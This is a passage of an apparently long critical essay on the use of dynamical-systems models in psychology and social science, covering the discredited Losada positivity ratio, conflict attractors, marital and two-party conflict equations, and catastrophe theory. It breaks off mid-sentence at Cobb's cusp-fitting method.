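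To test the lower limit, they asked 188 university students in two samples to report their emotions daily for 28 days. Students whom a questionnaire had classed as flourishing averaged ratios of 3.2 and 3.4 in the two samples, and the others averaged 2.3 and 2.1, so the 2.9 threshold lay between the groups. By April 2013 the article had 322 scholarly citations, and the paperback of Fredrickson's popular book *Positivity* advertised "the 3-to-1 Ratio That Will Change Your Life".

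### Where the derivation fails

Nick Brown, a part-time master's student in his first term at the University of East London, was the first person to pursue the matter to publication in psychology. In November 2011 he sent two pages of mathematical objections to the physicist Alan Sokal, and the psychologist Harris Friedman joined the two men. According to Sokal, *American Psychologist*, which had published the 2005 article, rejected their manuscript without review because it expected comments within two to three months of publication. Sokal appealed, and the editor reversed the decision three hours later.

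Brown and colleagues found that Losada had met at most part of the first of the five conditions. He never showed how X, Y or Z changed during any meeting. Losada and Heaphy mentioned five years later that they had grouped the coded remarks into one-minute intervals, but they published only averages. Fredrickson and Losada wrote that the match between the model's output and the teams' records was statistically significant, but neither of the earlier papers contains such a comparison. It's also unclear whether X and Y were ratios or differences. Ratios of speech acts cannot be negative, but X and Y regularly are in the Lorenz system. Differences can be negative, but their size depends on whether one counts remarks per minute or per hour, and the Lorenz variables have no units.

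Losada also gave no reason for choosing these particular equations. He argued that inquiry and concern for others interact, and that their interaction should be represented by the product XY and should drive emotional space. But nothing in his observations favoured a product over any other combination, or showed that other pairs of variables do not interact. By contrast, biologists could check the growth and predation terms in the spruce budworm model separately. Lorenz also had a basis for his equations. As Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2014) point out in *Positive Psychology and Romantic Scientism*, he began with the standard equations of fluid dynamics and simplified them.

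Losada gave one argument for the connection with fluids. Lorenz's r, he wrote, represents the ratio of buoyancy to viscosity, and his best teams worked in a "buoyant" atmosphere while his worst were stuck in a "viscous" one. This argument confuses the literal and figurative senses of the two words. Brown and colleagues remark that by the same reasoning one could call a team's conversation "sparky" and predict its moods from the physics of electrical discharge. They add that the ratio of buoyancy to viscosity is the Grashof number, a different quantity from r.

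Setting r equal to the number of nexi makes the result depend on team size. Brown and colleagues infer that a nexus is a link from one member to another, so eight people can have at most 56. Five people can then have at most 20, so they could never reach 24.74, however well they got on. Two people can have at most 2, for which the formula gives a positivity ratio of −5.6. A ratio of positive to negative emotions cannot be negative, yet Fredrickson and Losada applied their threshold to couples.

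The close match in the table is also weaker evidence than it seems. The formula is a straight line through three points, and Losada and Heaphy gave no sound reason for its constants. The nexi counts are averages rounded to whole numbers, and rounding alone could shift a prediction by up to 0.19. Yet all three predictions fall within 0.02 of the ratios in the coded talk, which is closer than we would expect even from a correct theory with counts this coarse.

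Even someone who accepts everything up to this point has no reason to believe that the threshold is 2.9013. The number 16 is only the starting value of a computer run, and it doesn't affect the strange attractor. Starting at 10 would have made the threshold 5.15. If Saltzman had chosen σ = 16 for his illustration, the threshold would have been 4.17, though the attractor would have looked much the same.

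Two of the errors are purely mathematical. Losada's middling teams, with r = 22, could not have ended in a limit cycle, because below 24.06 the Lorenz system settles at a fixed point. The mistake probably arose because it settles slowly. Near the fixed point, the system spirals inward by only about 6 per cent per circuit at r = 22, compared with 16 per cent at r = 18, so a computer run that stopped early would look like a closed loop at r = 22 and like an approach to a point at r = 18. The upper limit of 11.6346 is also wrong, because chaos does not end at r = 48.0256. A very narrow window of repeating motion appears to lie just above that value, from 48.0259 to 48.0271. This corresponds to positivity ratios from 11.6347 to 11.6352, and chaos returns above it.

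### The ratio without the mathematics

*American Psychologist* invited Fredrickson and Losada to respond, but Losada declined. In *Updated Thinking on Positivity Ratios*, Fredrickson (2013) said she had neither the expertise nor the insight to defend Losada's mathematics on her own. She defended the ratio with survey evidence and replaced the exact threshold with the rule "higher is better, within bounds". She and Losada also published a formal correction to the 2005 article, which withdrew its "modeling element" and "model-based predictions" but left the rest in place.

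Fredrickson still thought some kind of nonlinear model was needed to fit the data. Among 595 retail employees in Portugal, supervisors' ratings of creativity rose with the employees' positivity ratio up to about 3.6 and then fell. Studies of cancer patients and of hospital staff exposed to missile attacks found a similar curve that bent at about 3. She had also found that new university roommates grew closer over four weeks if their ratios were above 2.9, and that closeness did not change among those with lower ratios.

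Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2014), in *The Persistence of Wishful Thinking*, objected that Fredrickson had run together six claims, ranging from the strongest, that flourishing jumps at exactly 2.9013, to the weakest, that the relation between flourishing and the ratio is curved somewhere. They found evidence only for the weakest. Two averages on either side of 2.9 are not evidence of a jump, because a straight-line relation would also produce them. Sorting students into flourishing and not flourishing had discarded the information needed to distinguish a jump from a straight line. The roommate study has the same weakness, since an effect that grows gradually may be too small to detect in the lower group.

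The raw data from 2005 no longer existed, but the published averages and test statistics were enough for a rough check. If the two groups' ratios were equally spread out, the highest ratio among students who were not flourishing must have been at least 3.7 in one sample and 4.6 in the other. Assuming a bell-shaped distribution, Brown and colleagues estimated that about 36 per cent of these students were above 2.9013. On the same assumptions, roughly two fifths of the flourishing students were below it, so the groups overlap too much for the threshold to separate two conditions.

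They then obtained the Portuguese data and showed that most of the curvature came from the choice of scale. The ratio of positive to negative emotion can grow without limit, but a creativity rating stops at 5, so the relation cannot stay linear. The natural alternative is the share of emotions that are positive, P/(P + N), which runs from 0 to 1. Raising the ratio from 1 to 3 raises this share from 0.5 to 0.75, but raising it from 3 to 9 raises the share only to 0.9. Anything proportional to the share therefore flattens out when plotted against the ratio, and a parabola fitted to a flattening curve can show a false peak. Plotted against the share, the Portuguese relation was almost straight. The remaining curvature was statistically significant but made little difference where most of the data lay. The scatter plot showed no jump, no stretch of rapid change and no point at which growth switched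 from speeding up to slowing down.

The strongest evidence against the two limits came from a survey that Fredrickson cited in support. Manfred Diehl and colleagues followed 239 adults for 30 days. The young adults' ratios fitted a threshold near 3, but in the middle-aged and older groups even languishing people averaged 3 or more. Mental health kept improving up to the highest average ratios in the study, 14.8 among the middle-aged and 26.7 among the old, both well above the level at which flourishing was supposed to break down.

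Stephen Guastello defended the wider field in a 2014 comment, *Nonlinear dynamical models in psychology are widespread and testable*. He argued that researchers can test such models with time-series data and that real data support several of them. Brown and colleagues agreed that such tests are possible, but took no position on his particular tests or models. His argument does not support Losada's model, because Losada published no time series to test. Carol Nickerson distinguished theories about how one person changes over time from theories about how people differ at one time. Attractors concern change over time, but comparing average ratios between groups of students tests only the second kind of theory. Fredrickson and Losada had 28 consecutive daily reports from each student, which could at least have shown whether a student's mood returned to its usual level after a bad day.

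Some researchers still cited the threshold after its derivation was discredited. *Positivity Ratio and Well-Being Among Teachers* (Rusu and Colomeischi, 2020), a study of 1,335 Romanian teachers published seven years after the critique, describes 2.9 as a critical value in its introduction. Other researchers have kept the ratio but dropped the threshold. *From wisdom to efficacy*, a 2025 study of university students, treats the ratio as a continuous measure and checks the results against the simple difference between positive and negative feeling.

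### The same equations applied to an epidemic

*Could Society Itself Spiral into a Lorenz-Like Chaos* (de Carvalho, 2025) proposes the Lorenz equations as a model of how a population reacts to an epidemic. X becomes T, the tendency to behave in ways that spread infection. Y becomes I, the perceived level of infection, and Z becomes M, the collective memory that sustains precautions. The parameter r, now written r₀, stands for the population's susceptibility. De Carvalho knew of no earlier application of the Lorenz system to social behaviour, although Losada and his co-authors had published three.

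As susceptibility rises, the model goes from indifference to two alternative lasting responses and then to chaotic swings between alarm and fatigue. De Carvalho has no data on any of the variables and does not explain how anyone might measure them. The story also conflicts with the equations. The first one is

dT/dt = σ(I − T)

so the more infection people perceive, the more riskily they come to behave. De Carvalho describes the opposite, with people tightening their precautions as perceived risk rises, and the accompanying diagram marks this influence with a minus sign.

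The simplest way to correct the sign is to write dT/dt = −σ(I + T), so that perceived infection lowers risky behaviour. The quantity (r₀/σ)T² + I² + M² then shrinks continuously, and all three variables decay to zero from any starting point and for any positive r₀. The corrected model therefore has no alternative responses, recurring waves or chaos. All the behaviour that de Carvalho interprets depends on the original sign, which contradicts the interpretation.

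De Carvalho defines T, I and M as zero or more, but T and I are negative at one of the two fixed points that represent lasting responses. At r₀ = 28, the value used to draw the butterfly, both are about −8.5. In a fluid, a negative X means that the rolls turn the other way. A population's movement cannot be negative, but de Carvalho reads this point as denialism. One wing of the butterfly surrounds it, so the chaotic swings repeatedly pass through values that the variables cannot take. De Carvalho also describes one response as vigilant, with high perceived risk, strong memory and little transmission, and the other as relaxed, with the opposite. In the equations, T equals I at every fixed point, so high perceived risk never goes with low transmission. M is r₀ − 1 at both of these points, so memory is equally strong in the two responses.

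De Carvalho acknowledges that the model treats everyone as alike and leaves out sudden shocks, and calls the strange attractor a metaphor for unstable social behaviour. But the paper uses the words "Empirically, we conclude" to introduce the claim that societies facing similar epidemics can react very differently, although this claim is not based on observations of any society.

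## Intractable conflict described as an attractor

Losada and de Carvalho took equations from physics and then looked for social quantities to put into them. The psychologist Peter Coleman, who directs a conflict-resolution centre at Columbia University, worked with the social psychologists Robin Vallacher and Andrzej Nowak and their colleague Lan Bui-Wrzosinska. They first described long conflicts in words as attractors, and wrote equations for them afterwards.

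The group studies *intractable* conflicts, which are destructive, last a long time and resist attempts to settle them. Vallacher, Coleman and colleagues (2013), in *Attracted to Conflict*, estimate that these make up 5 to 7 per cent of all conflicts between individuals, groups and countries. Coleman had already listed more than 50 factors associated with them. In Northern Ireland, for example, religion, national identity, unequal housing and terrorism all played a part. *Rethinking intractable conflict* (2010) describes this list as an "embarrassment of riches" for anyone who wants a theory. The group hoped that a single mechanism would explain why such different factors all produce conflicts that are hard to settle.

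### A pattern that restores itself

Coleman, Vallacher and Nowak (2007), in *Intractable conflict as an attractor*, explain the persistence of intractable conflict by feedback among what people believe, remember and do. Coleman's example of a healthy relationship is a friend who is always late and exaggerates, but is also kind and funny. If the friend does something hurtful, the good qualities limit the anger. As a conflict escalates, the separate judgments come to support the same conclusion. A concession from the other side looks like a trick, memories of old injuries make that suspicion plausible, and the hostile reply provokes a new injury. People still hear conciliatory ideas, but they find only the hostile ones credible.

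This would explain why the effects of peace efforts fade. If mediators change how people behave for a while but don't change the feedback, the old pattern comes back. Mediators may even become part of that pattern. When Columbia's president set up a committee to examine an Israeli–Palestinian dispute on campus, the committee provoked further reactions.

The group also thinks that a relationship can have a second, *latent* attractor that nobody notices while the first one is in control. Two hostile communities may have built up enough friendly contacts for peace to hold by itself, if some event ever moved them that far. Vallacher and colleagues derive three strategies from this picture:

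- *Deconstruct the hostile attractor.* Mediators break the links that make each issue stand for all the others, for instance by getting the parties to treat a dispute over water separately from past killings.
- *Build a latent attractor.* They collect the few friendly experiences that do not fit the hostile picture and connect them, without expecting any visible change at first.
- *Change the number or type of attractors.* They look for conditions that determine whether a hostile attractor can exist at all. In the terms of Strogatz's textbook, this strategy aims at a bifurcation, while the second prepares for a push across the threshold.

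Latent attractors are the weakest part of the current account because an analyst can fit them, like thresholds, to any outcome in hindsight. The idea has empirical content only if someone detects the attractor before the event that reveals it, for example by measuring contacts between many pairs of hostile communities and predicting which pairs will make peace after a similar shock.

The group's historical evidence is also loose. Jones (2015) reports in *Intractable Conflict* that the political scientists Paul Diehl and Gary Goertz found that 95 per cent of intractable conflicts begin, and 75 per cent end, within ten years of a major political shock. Coleman reads this as slow change that eventually reaches a tipping point. But if most years in modern history fall within ten years of some major shock, most conflicts would begin and end in such years whatever their cause. Jones also reports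 that Coleman compares conflict attractors to black holes, which "suck people in and won't let go", but this describes an absorbing state rather than an attractor.

### Choosing the state variable

It is unclear what moves towards the attractor. In most of the 2007 account it is a pattern of thinking, feeling and acting. Elsewhere it is the intensity of the conflict, which jumps when the forces promoting the conflict pass a threshold and drops only when those forces have become much weaker. *Behavioral Repertoire in Conflict Escalation* (Bui-Wrzosinska, Nowak and Strawinska-Zanko, 2010) uses a network of possible behaviours that settles into one of several configurations, and calls this only "one of possible interpretations" of a conflict attractor. These choices can lead to different conclusions about the same events. After a ceasefire, for example, a conflict is less intense, but the pattern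 of beliefs may not have changed.

*Power and limits of dynamical systems theory in conflict analysis* (Hoffmann, 2007) focuses on this problem. Michael Hoffmann, a philosopher at Georgia Tech, liked the approach. But Coleman's group advised mediators to begin by identifying the relevant elements of a conflict and the links between them, and Hoffmann replied that this step is the difficult one, because nobody can describe how elements change before deciding what they are.

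Hoffmann knew of no mathematical model of conflict in this tradition, so he examined a related model by Nowak, Vallacher and Michal Zochowski, which describes how two people's personalities form as they adjust to each other. Each person's behaviour at the next moment depends on both people's current behaviour, the strength of the coupling between them, and a control parameter r, a single number that stands for that person's traits, moods and values. Hoffmann could not find out how r changed during the simulations. In an earlier book, Nowak and Vallacher wrote that they had varied it themselves. If so, the model did not produce the changes in personality. He also argued that a careful case study of a conflict would be of little use if all its details were reduced to a single parameter like r.

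Hoffmann also thought such models were circular, because a modeller can justify the equations only by comparing their output with an outcome already known. But a modeller can fit the equations to some observations and test them on others, as Ludwig's budworm team in effect did when their model accounted for the outbreaks that insecticide prolonged. Hoffmann was right, though, that a simulation by itself shows only that a development is logically possible.

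### Equations for married couples

Equations for at least one kind of conflict did exist by then. The psychologist John Gottman and the mathematician James Murray had published a model of married couples in 2002. Couples talked for about fifteen minutes about something they disagreed on, and coders scored each turn of speech by its positive and negative content. If x is the wife's score and y is the husband's, the model is

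x(t + 1) = r₁x(t) + a₁ + I₁(y(t))

y(t + 1) = r₂y(t) + a₂ + I₂(x(t + 1))

Here r is emotional inertia, the share of a person's present mood that carries over to the next turn. The constant a is specific to each person, and the function I gives the partner's influence. Gottman and Murray estimated r and a from the turns at which the partner's score was zero and so had no influence. Together, r and a give the score at which a person would settle without the partner's influence, a/(1 − r). At the other turns, Gottman and Murray attributed to the partner whatever r and a could not account for. A couple's steady states are the points at which both scores stay constant, and a couple may have more than one.

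This model comes much closer to meeting the conditions that Brown and colleagues set out than anything in Losada's work. Its variables are defined, other people can repeat the coding, and the constants come from the couple's own conversation. But a second stable state is usually an extrapolation, because it depends on the assumed shape of the influence function in a range of moods that the couple may hardly have shown in fifteen minutes.

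Gottman became famous for predicting divorce, with widely quoted accuracies of 90 per cent or more. Critics objected that he had fitted the prediction formulas to couples whose fate he already knew. A formula with several adjustable constants can fit accidental features of a small sample, so its accuracy there overstates how well it will do with new couples. In 2001 the psychologists Richard Heyman and Amy Smith Slep fitted a formula to one half of a large survey sample and found that it did much worse on the other half. A high percentage of correct forecasts can also mislead, because if 10 couples in 100 divorce, predicting that none will is right 90 per cent of the time. Even a successful forecast made in advance would not confirm the attractors, because unhappy couples may divorce more often whether or not their moods have a steady state.

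### Equations for two hostile parties

Coleman's group built its own model on Gottman's. Liebovitch, Naudot and colleagues (2008), in *Dynamics of Two-Actor Cooperation-Competition Conflict Models*, use continuous time and one fixed influence function:

dx/dt = mx + b₁ + c₁ tanh(y)

dy/dt = my + b₂ + c₂ tanh(x)

The parties may be people, groups or nations, and x and y are their emotional states, positive or negative. The parameter m is negative and pulls each party back towards neutral. The b terms represent the mood each would have alone. The function tanh is roughly proportional to its argument for small values and levels off at −1 and 1, so neither party's influence can grow without limit. If c is positive, a party responds in kind, which Liebovitch and colleagues call cooperation. If c is negative, one party's good mood worsens the other's, which they call competition.

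With m = −0.9 and b = 0, both parties end up neutral if both values of c are smaller than 0.9 in size. Solving the equations with both at 3 gives two attractors, x = y = 3.32 and x = y = −3.32. With both at −3, one party ends at 3.32 and the other at −3.32. If one party responds in kind and the other competes, their moods swing back and forth less and less until they settle at neutral.

The model does reproduce the way peace efforts fade. When both parties respond in kind with c = 3, the threshold is the line x + y = 0. Suppose both are at −3.32 and one makes a great peace effort that raises its mood to 3. The sum is still negative, so both return to −3.32. The effort succeeds only if that party gets above 3.32 or the other improves as well.

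The equations also contain hysteresis, although Liebovitch and colleagues did not look for it, because they kept b at or very near zero. If b falls equally for both parties, a friendly pair stays friendly until b reaches −1.42, and then both drop to about −4.9. Raising b equally for both restores friendship only when b reaches 1.42. A researcher could test this by measuring how each party feels when the other is not involved, which is what b determines.

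It is less clear that the model describes the conflicts the group set out to explain. Two sides that hate each other and both suffer correspond to the lower attractor in the case labelled "cooperation", but Liebovitch and colleagues apply the word "intractable" to competition. In their simulations, strong competition ends with a winner and a loser unless the two parties are exactly alike, and weak competition leaves both neutral, so the two never both stay miserable. Even when the parties are identical, the equations do not meet the condition for an exact landscape, so the balls and valleys in the group's other writings do not strictly depict its model.

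In Liebovitch and colleagues' model, cooperating parties end up in similar moods and competing parties in opposite ones, as the psychologist Morton Deutsch had observed. They count this as support for the model, but they chose the influence functions to express Deutsch's idea, so the agreement was built in. Their most interesting prediction is that a losing party can reverse the outcome by temporarily responding in kind. In their simulation, a switch lasting 0.75 units of time does not change the final outcome, but one lasting 1.5 makes the loser the winner.

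They also predict how often such a switch is useful, but they contradict themselves. In one passage, more inertia makes switches useful more often, while in a later one, the frequency of switches is inversely proportional to inertia. The confusion probably comes from calling m inertia. Gottman's r is 1 + m, so a larger pull back to neutral means less inertia in the usual sense.

The 2008 paper has no data, but it sketches an experiment in which a confederate of the researchers responds negatively to everything a volunteer says, and the volunteer is expected to alternate between negative and positive responses. This alternation does not follow from the equations, in which c is a constant. They describe what happens if someone switches but do not predict whether anyone will. Researchers are still extending the model mathematically. *Asymmetric Outcomes in Two-Actor Conflict Dynamics* (2025)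 uses analysis and simulation to study the effect of a parameter that earlier work had disregarded.

### Conversations about moral disputes

The group's main experiment came twelve years after the equations. In *Get Complicated*, Kugler and Coleman (2020) describe the earlier work on the model as "largely theoretical, even metaphorical" and set out to test the hypothesis that conflicts become intractable when people's thoughts, feelings and actions lose their complexity. They paired strangers who disagreed about a moral question such as abortion or euthanasia, gave them about 20 minutes to talk, and asked them to write a joint statement. They counted the outcome as intractable if a pair wrote no statement or a crudely reasoned one.

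A pilot study of 59 pairs in the United States compared the 12 pairs with the best statements and the 11 with the worst results. The successful pairs thought in more complex ways, felt more positive emotion relative to negative, and asked more questions relative to the time they spent arguing. The differences were very large, between 1.3 and 2.4 standard deviations, but leaving out the middle of a sample inflates such figures. If conversations had two strong attractors, most pairs should have ended near one extreme or the other, but 36 of the 59 fell in between.

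The main experiment, in Germany, had 44 pairs. Before talking, half the pairs read a text that set out opposing views and related them to each other. The other half read texts with much the same information, but each person's own view came first and the opposing view appeared as a counterargument.

| Measure | Text relating both views | Text favouring own view | Difference in standard deviations |
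|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of each person's written thoughts afterwards (1 to 7) | 4.20 | 2.47 | 1.99 |
| Typical ratio of positive to negative feeling | 4.5 | 1.9 | 0.62 |
| Typical ratio of asking to arguing | 0.15 | 0.04 | 1.66 |
| Pairs that wrote a joint statement | 22 of 22 | 10 of 22 | – |
| Quality of the statement, if written (1 to 5) | 3.59 | 2.10 | 0.97 |

A short text evidently can change how such a conversation goes, but what caused the change is less certain. One text told readers that it is important to consider different perspectives, and the other that it is important to have a clear one. Kugler and Coleman acknowledge that some participants may therefore have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Every pair read one of the two texts, so complexity may have helped the successful group, or one-sidedness may have hurt the other. Participants also rated their feelings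 after the conversation, when they knew how it had ended, so the outcome may have affected their ratings.

Kugler and Coleman took their measures of feeling, and of asking versus arguing, partly from Losada's studies of business teams, and they cite those studies as evidence without mentioning the critique. They did not use his equations or threshold, and their results do not depend on them.

None of this tests for an attractor. The researchers recorded feelings second by second, but analysed averages and left dynamical methods for later. They did not disturb a conversation halfway through to see whether it recovered, bring the pairs back a month later, or try to reverse the text's effect with an opposite text. The experiment shows that different texts lead to different outcomes, which would also happen in a system with a single attractor that moves with its conditions. A 20-minute talk between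 strangers is also very different from a feud that has lasted for decades.

A hysteresis experiment is possible in principle. Hoffmann describes a series of drawings that change gradually from a man's face into a woman's figure. Whichever end people start from, they go on seeing the first image well into the series. Bui-Wrzosinska, Gelfand and colleagues developed imaginary scenarios that escalate step by step, and tried them in a preliminary study. People could read such a scenario in escalating order and then in reverse. If they stayed hostile on the way down at provocations they had tolerated on the way up, that would be evidence of hysteresis, provided that the gap did not close in a slower repeat of the test.

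### Advice for mediators

Hoffmann argued that mediators could use the programme's vocabulary without its equations, to map a conflict's events and feedback loops or to have negotiators draw how their own dispute developed. He also valued the advice to change the range of states a relationship can settle into, and not to judge success by spectacular but temporary improvements. *Intractable conflict as a dynamical system*, the James S. McDonnell Foundation's description of a grant to the group, notes that the framework had already been used to train conflict-resolution professionals when its only tests were preliminary computer simulations.

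The attractor metaphor may be useful without being true, but much of the advice drawn from it is older. Dialogue organisations were already giving people balanced accounts of opposing views, and in the 1960s the psychologist Charles Osgood recommended that one side in a conflict begin reducing tension by itself, through a series of concessions. To show that the metaphor improves on such advice, its supporters need a case in which it leads to different advice.

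The attractor model may lead to a different prediction about the timing of concessions. If each concession simply adds to trust, ten small ones should achieve about as much over two years as over two months. If a hostile attractor keeps pulling the parties back, the same ten could succeed in quick succession but fail when spread out, because the effect of each would fade before the next.

Supporters could also run a randomised trial in which some mediators learn the attractor approach and others get equally long training in an established method. A few years later, researchers who did not know which training each mediator had received would check whether the settlements had held. Vallacher and colleagues report that a quarter of wars ended by negotiation resume within five years. If ordinary settlements failed at that rate and the new training halved it, the trial would need about 150 disputes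 in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. There are too few wars for such a trial, but enough disputes between neighbours, in schools and at work.

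## Catastrophe theory and sudden changes of attitude

Coleman's group described conflicts that escalate at one level of provocation and calm down only at a much lower one. Zeeman and other mathematicians had drawn the same pattern as a folded surface in the 1970s, using *catastrophe theory*, the study of how smooth changes in conditions can cause sudden jumps. Unlike Losada's work, catastrophe theory seemed to offer a reason, based on a theorem, to expect a particular equation before anyone knew what drove the behaviour. Critics and defenders soon disagreed about what the theorem justified.

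### Thom's theorem

The French mathematician René Thom presented catastrophe theory in a 1972 book. He considered systems that always sit at the bottom of a valley in a landscape whose shape depends smoothly on a few parameters. When a system's valley disappears, the system drops into another. Thom found that with at most four parameters, this can happen in only seven basic ways, called the *elementary catastrophes*.

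In *Zeeman's Catastrophe Machine*, Poston and Woodcock set out the conditions under which the seven forms of catastrophe theory apply. The system must settle into a minimum of its potential so quickly that its path there does not matter, and the type of jump must survive any small change to the family of potentials. Even then, the seven forms hold only near the critical point, and only after a smooth change of the coordinates for the state and parameters.

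With one parameter, the only elementary catastrophe is the fold. With two there is also the *cusp*, given by dx/dt = α + βx − x³ with both α and β free to vary. On a plot with α on the horizontal axis and β on the vertical, the points where an attractor disappears form two curves that start together at α = β = 0 and spread apart as β grows. There are two attractors between the curves and one everywhere else.

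A system can therefore get from one attractor to the other in two ways. If α changes while β is high, the system stays on its original attractor until the values of α and β cross the far curve, and then it jumps to the other. If β falls, then α changes, and then β rises again, the system can go around the sharp point and reach the other attractor without a jump. Similarly, a liquid can turn into a gas without boiling if its temperature and pressure go around the critical point.

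### Dogs, wars and a prison

The British mathematician Christopher Zeeman was the main promoter of these ideas. His best-known example, from *Catastrophe Theory* (1976), is a dog that is both angry and afraid. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had proposed that a dog's open mouth shows its rage and its flattened ears show its fear. A dog that is only angry attacks, and one that is only frightened runs away. A dog that is both may do either, but is unlikely to stay indifferent. In the cubic equation, α is roughly rage minus fear, and β increases as rage and fear rise together. If an attacking dog becomes steadily more frightened, it keeps attacking until it suddenly flees.

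Zeeman applied the same surface to nations weighing a threat against the cost of war, to stock markets and to people in an argument. He concluded that the best way to persuade an emotional opponent is to state one's case and leave. Once the emotion fades, the opponent can change position gradually, which corresponds in the model to a path around the cusp point.

Zeeman listed five signs of a cusp: two typical behaviours under the same conditions, sudden jumps between them, hysteresis, intermediate behaviour that almost never occurs, and divergence, in which small initial differences lead to opposite outcomes. He advised anyone who found one sign to look for the other four.

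Zeeman also recognised that something has to keep the system on the surface. In his toy made from a cardboard disk and rubber bands, the tension in the bands does this, and the landscape can be calculated. For the dog he used the likelihood of each behaviour instead, and suggested that attractors in the brain underlie it. He thought this most plausible for moods, which he located in the primitive midbrain, and acknowledged that activity in the cerebral cortex is much more complex. His suggestion therefore gives little support to a cusp model of political opinions.

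Zeeman tried to model prison disturbances using real records. The London Mathematical Society's *Sir Christopher Zeeman Archive* lists two papers on the subject, from 1976 and 1977, that he wrote with C. S. Hall, P. J. Harrison, G. H. Marriage and P. H. Shapland. The team studied Gartree, an English prison where a riot broke out in November 1972. The state variable was the level of disorder. Tension among the prisoners served as α, and alienation, meaning division and a breakdown of communication, served as β. The team scored tension by combining counts of prisoners reporting sick, applications to see the governor and welfare visits, and scored alienation by combining punishments and segregation.

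According to the model, disorder in a prison with little alienation rises and falls gradually with tension. In a prison with a lot of alienation, tension can build for weeks with little disorder before a riot breaks out, and order returns only when tension has dropped far below the level at which the riot began.

The scores are a weak basis for this claim. Adding the counts together requires deciding how many sick reports equal one application to the governor, and a different choice would move some weeks into or out of the region with two attractors. Staff also punish and segregate prisoners because of disorder, so alienation scored this way is partly a result of the behaviour it is meant to explain. And one prison has too few riots in a year to fix the position of two curves.

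### What the theorem does not justify

In 1977 the mathematicians Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann published a long attack on catastrophe models in *Nature*, and *Science* covered the dispute under the headline "The Emperor Has No Clothes". Their central mathematical objection was that Thom's theorem is local and holds only up to a change of coordinates. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a cusp over the full range of variables chosen for convenience, such as threat and cost.

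Two modes of behaviour and a jump between them are evidence of a fold at most. Thom's theorem allows a surface with two parameters to have folds without a cusp. For example, if a system follows dx/dt = α + x − x³ and a second measured factor has no influence, the system has two attractors at every level of that factor when α is near zero. The two folds never meet, so there is no cusp. Zeeman nevertheless wrote that, because the dog's behaviour has two modes for some combinations of rage and fear, one can "deduce the shape of the entire surface".

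The freedom to change coordinates also removes most numerical predictions. In the cubic, the value of α at which an attractor disappears grows as β to the power 3/2. If a researcher scores alienation on an unevenly stretched version of β, the power is different, and the theorem does not determine how the scale is stretched. The new α may even be a mixture of tension and alienation. The remaining predictions are mostly qualitative, and qualitative features are much easier to find in a record after the event.

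In *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, Sussmann and Zahler (1978) examined a model of war by Zeeman and C. A. Isnard and concluded that its catastrophes do not explain real behaviour and only restate that discontinuities exist.

The mathematician Ian Stewart, one of Zeeman's colleagues at Warwick, answered the critics in *Catastrophe Theory*, a report to the US Office of Naval Research edited by Johnson and Lacher (1983). He conceded that the theorem does not describe every kind of discontinuity, and said that people who believed otherwise had misunderstood articles written for laypeople. But the readers had not misunderstood, because Zeeman had told them in *Scientific American* that any process in which a gradual cause produces a sudden result "must be described by a catastrophe".

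Stewart's better argument is that the theorem identifies the simplest surfaces to try first, much as a statistician first tries a straight line. He thought the charge of restating the data would apply equally to Ohm's law, which only describes a straight line through measurements. But once physicists had the line, they could ask how its slope, the resistance, varied from one metal to another. Likewise, someone who finds a hysteresis loop can ask how wide it is in different species. This is a fair defence of fitting cusps to data, but it means giving up the claim that the theorem guarantees them.

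Stewart described three cases in which researchers had collected the data:

- *Sunfish.* Zeeman had predicted that a fish guarding its nest would start attacking an intruder at one distance and stop chasing it at a greater one. Patrick Colgan and colleagues moved a wooden dummy towards and away from nests in a Canadian lake. The fish attacked when it came within about 13 cm and gave up at about 18 cm.
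- *Thyroid patients.* About a third of the patients whose overactive thyroid glands Fritz Seif studied after surgery developed the opposite disorder, because the pituitary gland had stopped responding to a hormone. Seif found two modes in 422 measurements of this response. He reasoned that a temporary dose of another hormone would push the pituitary back to its normal state, where it would stay after the injections stopped. The treatment worked.
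- *Ambiguous drawings.* Stewart and the psychologist Peter Peregoy showed students an array of drawings like those Hoffmann described, between a man's face and a woman's figure, and asked them to rate each from −5 to +5. A cusp fitted the ratings better than any linear model.

Seif's result is the most persuasive because a temporary push had a lasting effect, which an ordinary steep response could not produce. The evidence from fish is less clear, because a fish whose aggression takes a few seconds to fade would also chase an intruder past the point at which the attack began. Only a test with a slower dummy could show whether the gap between where the attack starts and where it stops closes.

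When students saw the drawings in sequence, their perception at first changed late, as the cusp model predicts. When the sequence ran backwards, they had learned to expect the change and switched early, near the point where both interpretations were equally plausible. The hysteresis therefore disappeared after a single pass. Unlike a disk held by rubber bands, people can anticipate a change, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to test opinions by the same method.

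### Attitudes as a cusp

In the cusp model of attitudes, x is a person's opinion, α is the balance of information for and against, and β is *involvement*, or how much the issue matters to that person. The psychologists Bibb Latané and Andrzej Nowak proposed in 1994 that attitudes are like positions on a scale when involvement is low and like categories when it is high. An uninvolved person's opinion changes gradually with the information, while an involved person keeps supporting a policy after the evidence has turned against it, then quite suddenly becomes an opponent.

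The amount of contrary evidence needed to change a person's mind rises steeply with involvement. A supporter with β = 1 changes sides when α reaches −0.385, while one with β = 3 changes sides only at −2 and returns only at +2. *Breakdown of metastable political duopoly due to asymmetry of emotions* (2015) gives a simple version of the idea, in which information that would change a calm person's opinion does not change an agitated person's. But in its simplified simulation, agitated people refuse contrary information altogether. This does not fit the cusp, in which even highly involved people eventually give way, although the two responses look the same until the evidence becomes overwhelming.

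Four of Zeeman's signs are relevant to the model, but each has other possible explanations. Two modes in the attitudes of involved people may mean only that there are two kinds of involved people. The middle of the scale may be empty because many people who tick the midpoint have no opinion, and people who care about an issue usually have one. An apparent jump may be a gradual change that happened between two interviews. Hysteresis is the hardest to explain away, but people who absorb news slowly or want to appear consistent will also lag behind the evidence.

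The more distinctive prediction is that jumps and hysteresis should be absent below some level of involvement, and that above it the gap between the two switching points should widen as involvement rises. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (2014) describes a rival model in which a person's opinion is a spread of probabilities and the person discounts messages that are far from it. If the source is credible enough, the shift in the most probable opinion drops abruptly once the message goes beyond a certain distance. The paper relates high credibility to low involvement, so in this model the discontinuity occurs when involvement is low. The spread of probabilities as a whole changes smoothly, so finding the discontinuity also depends on what one measures. An experiment that varied involvement and the strength of a message could therefore distinguish the two models.

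### Fitting a cusp to a survey

Early applications placed the cusp by eye. Around 1980 the statistician Loren Cobb developed a way to estimate it. He added random disturbances to the cubic equation and worked out how often the system would be found at each value in the long run. The probability of an answer y is proportional to

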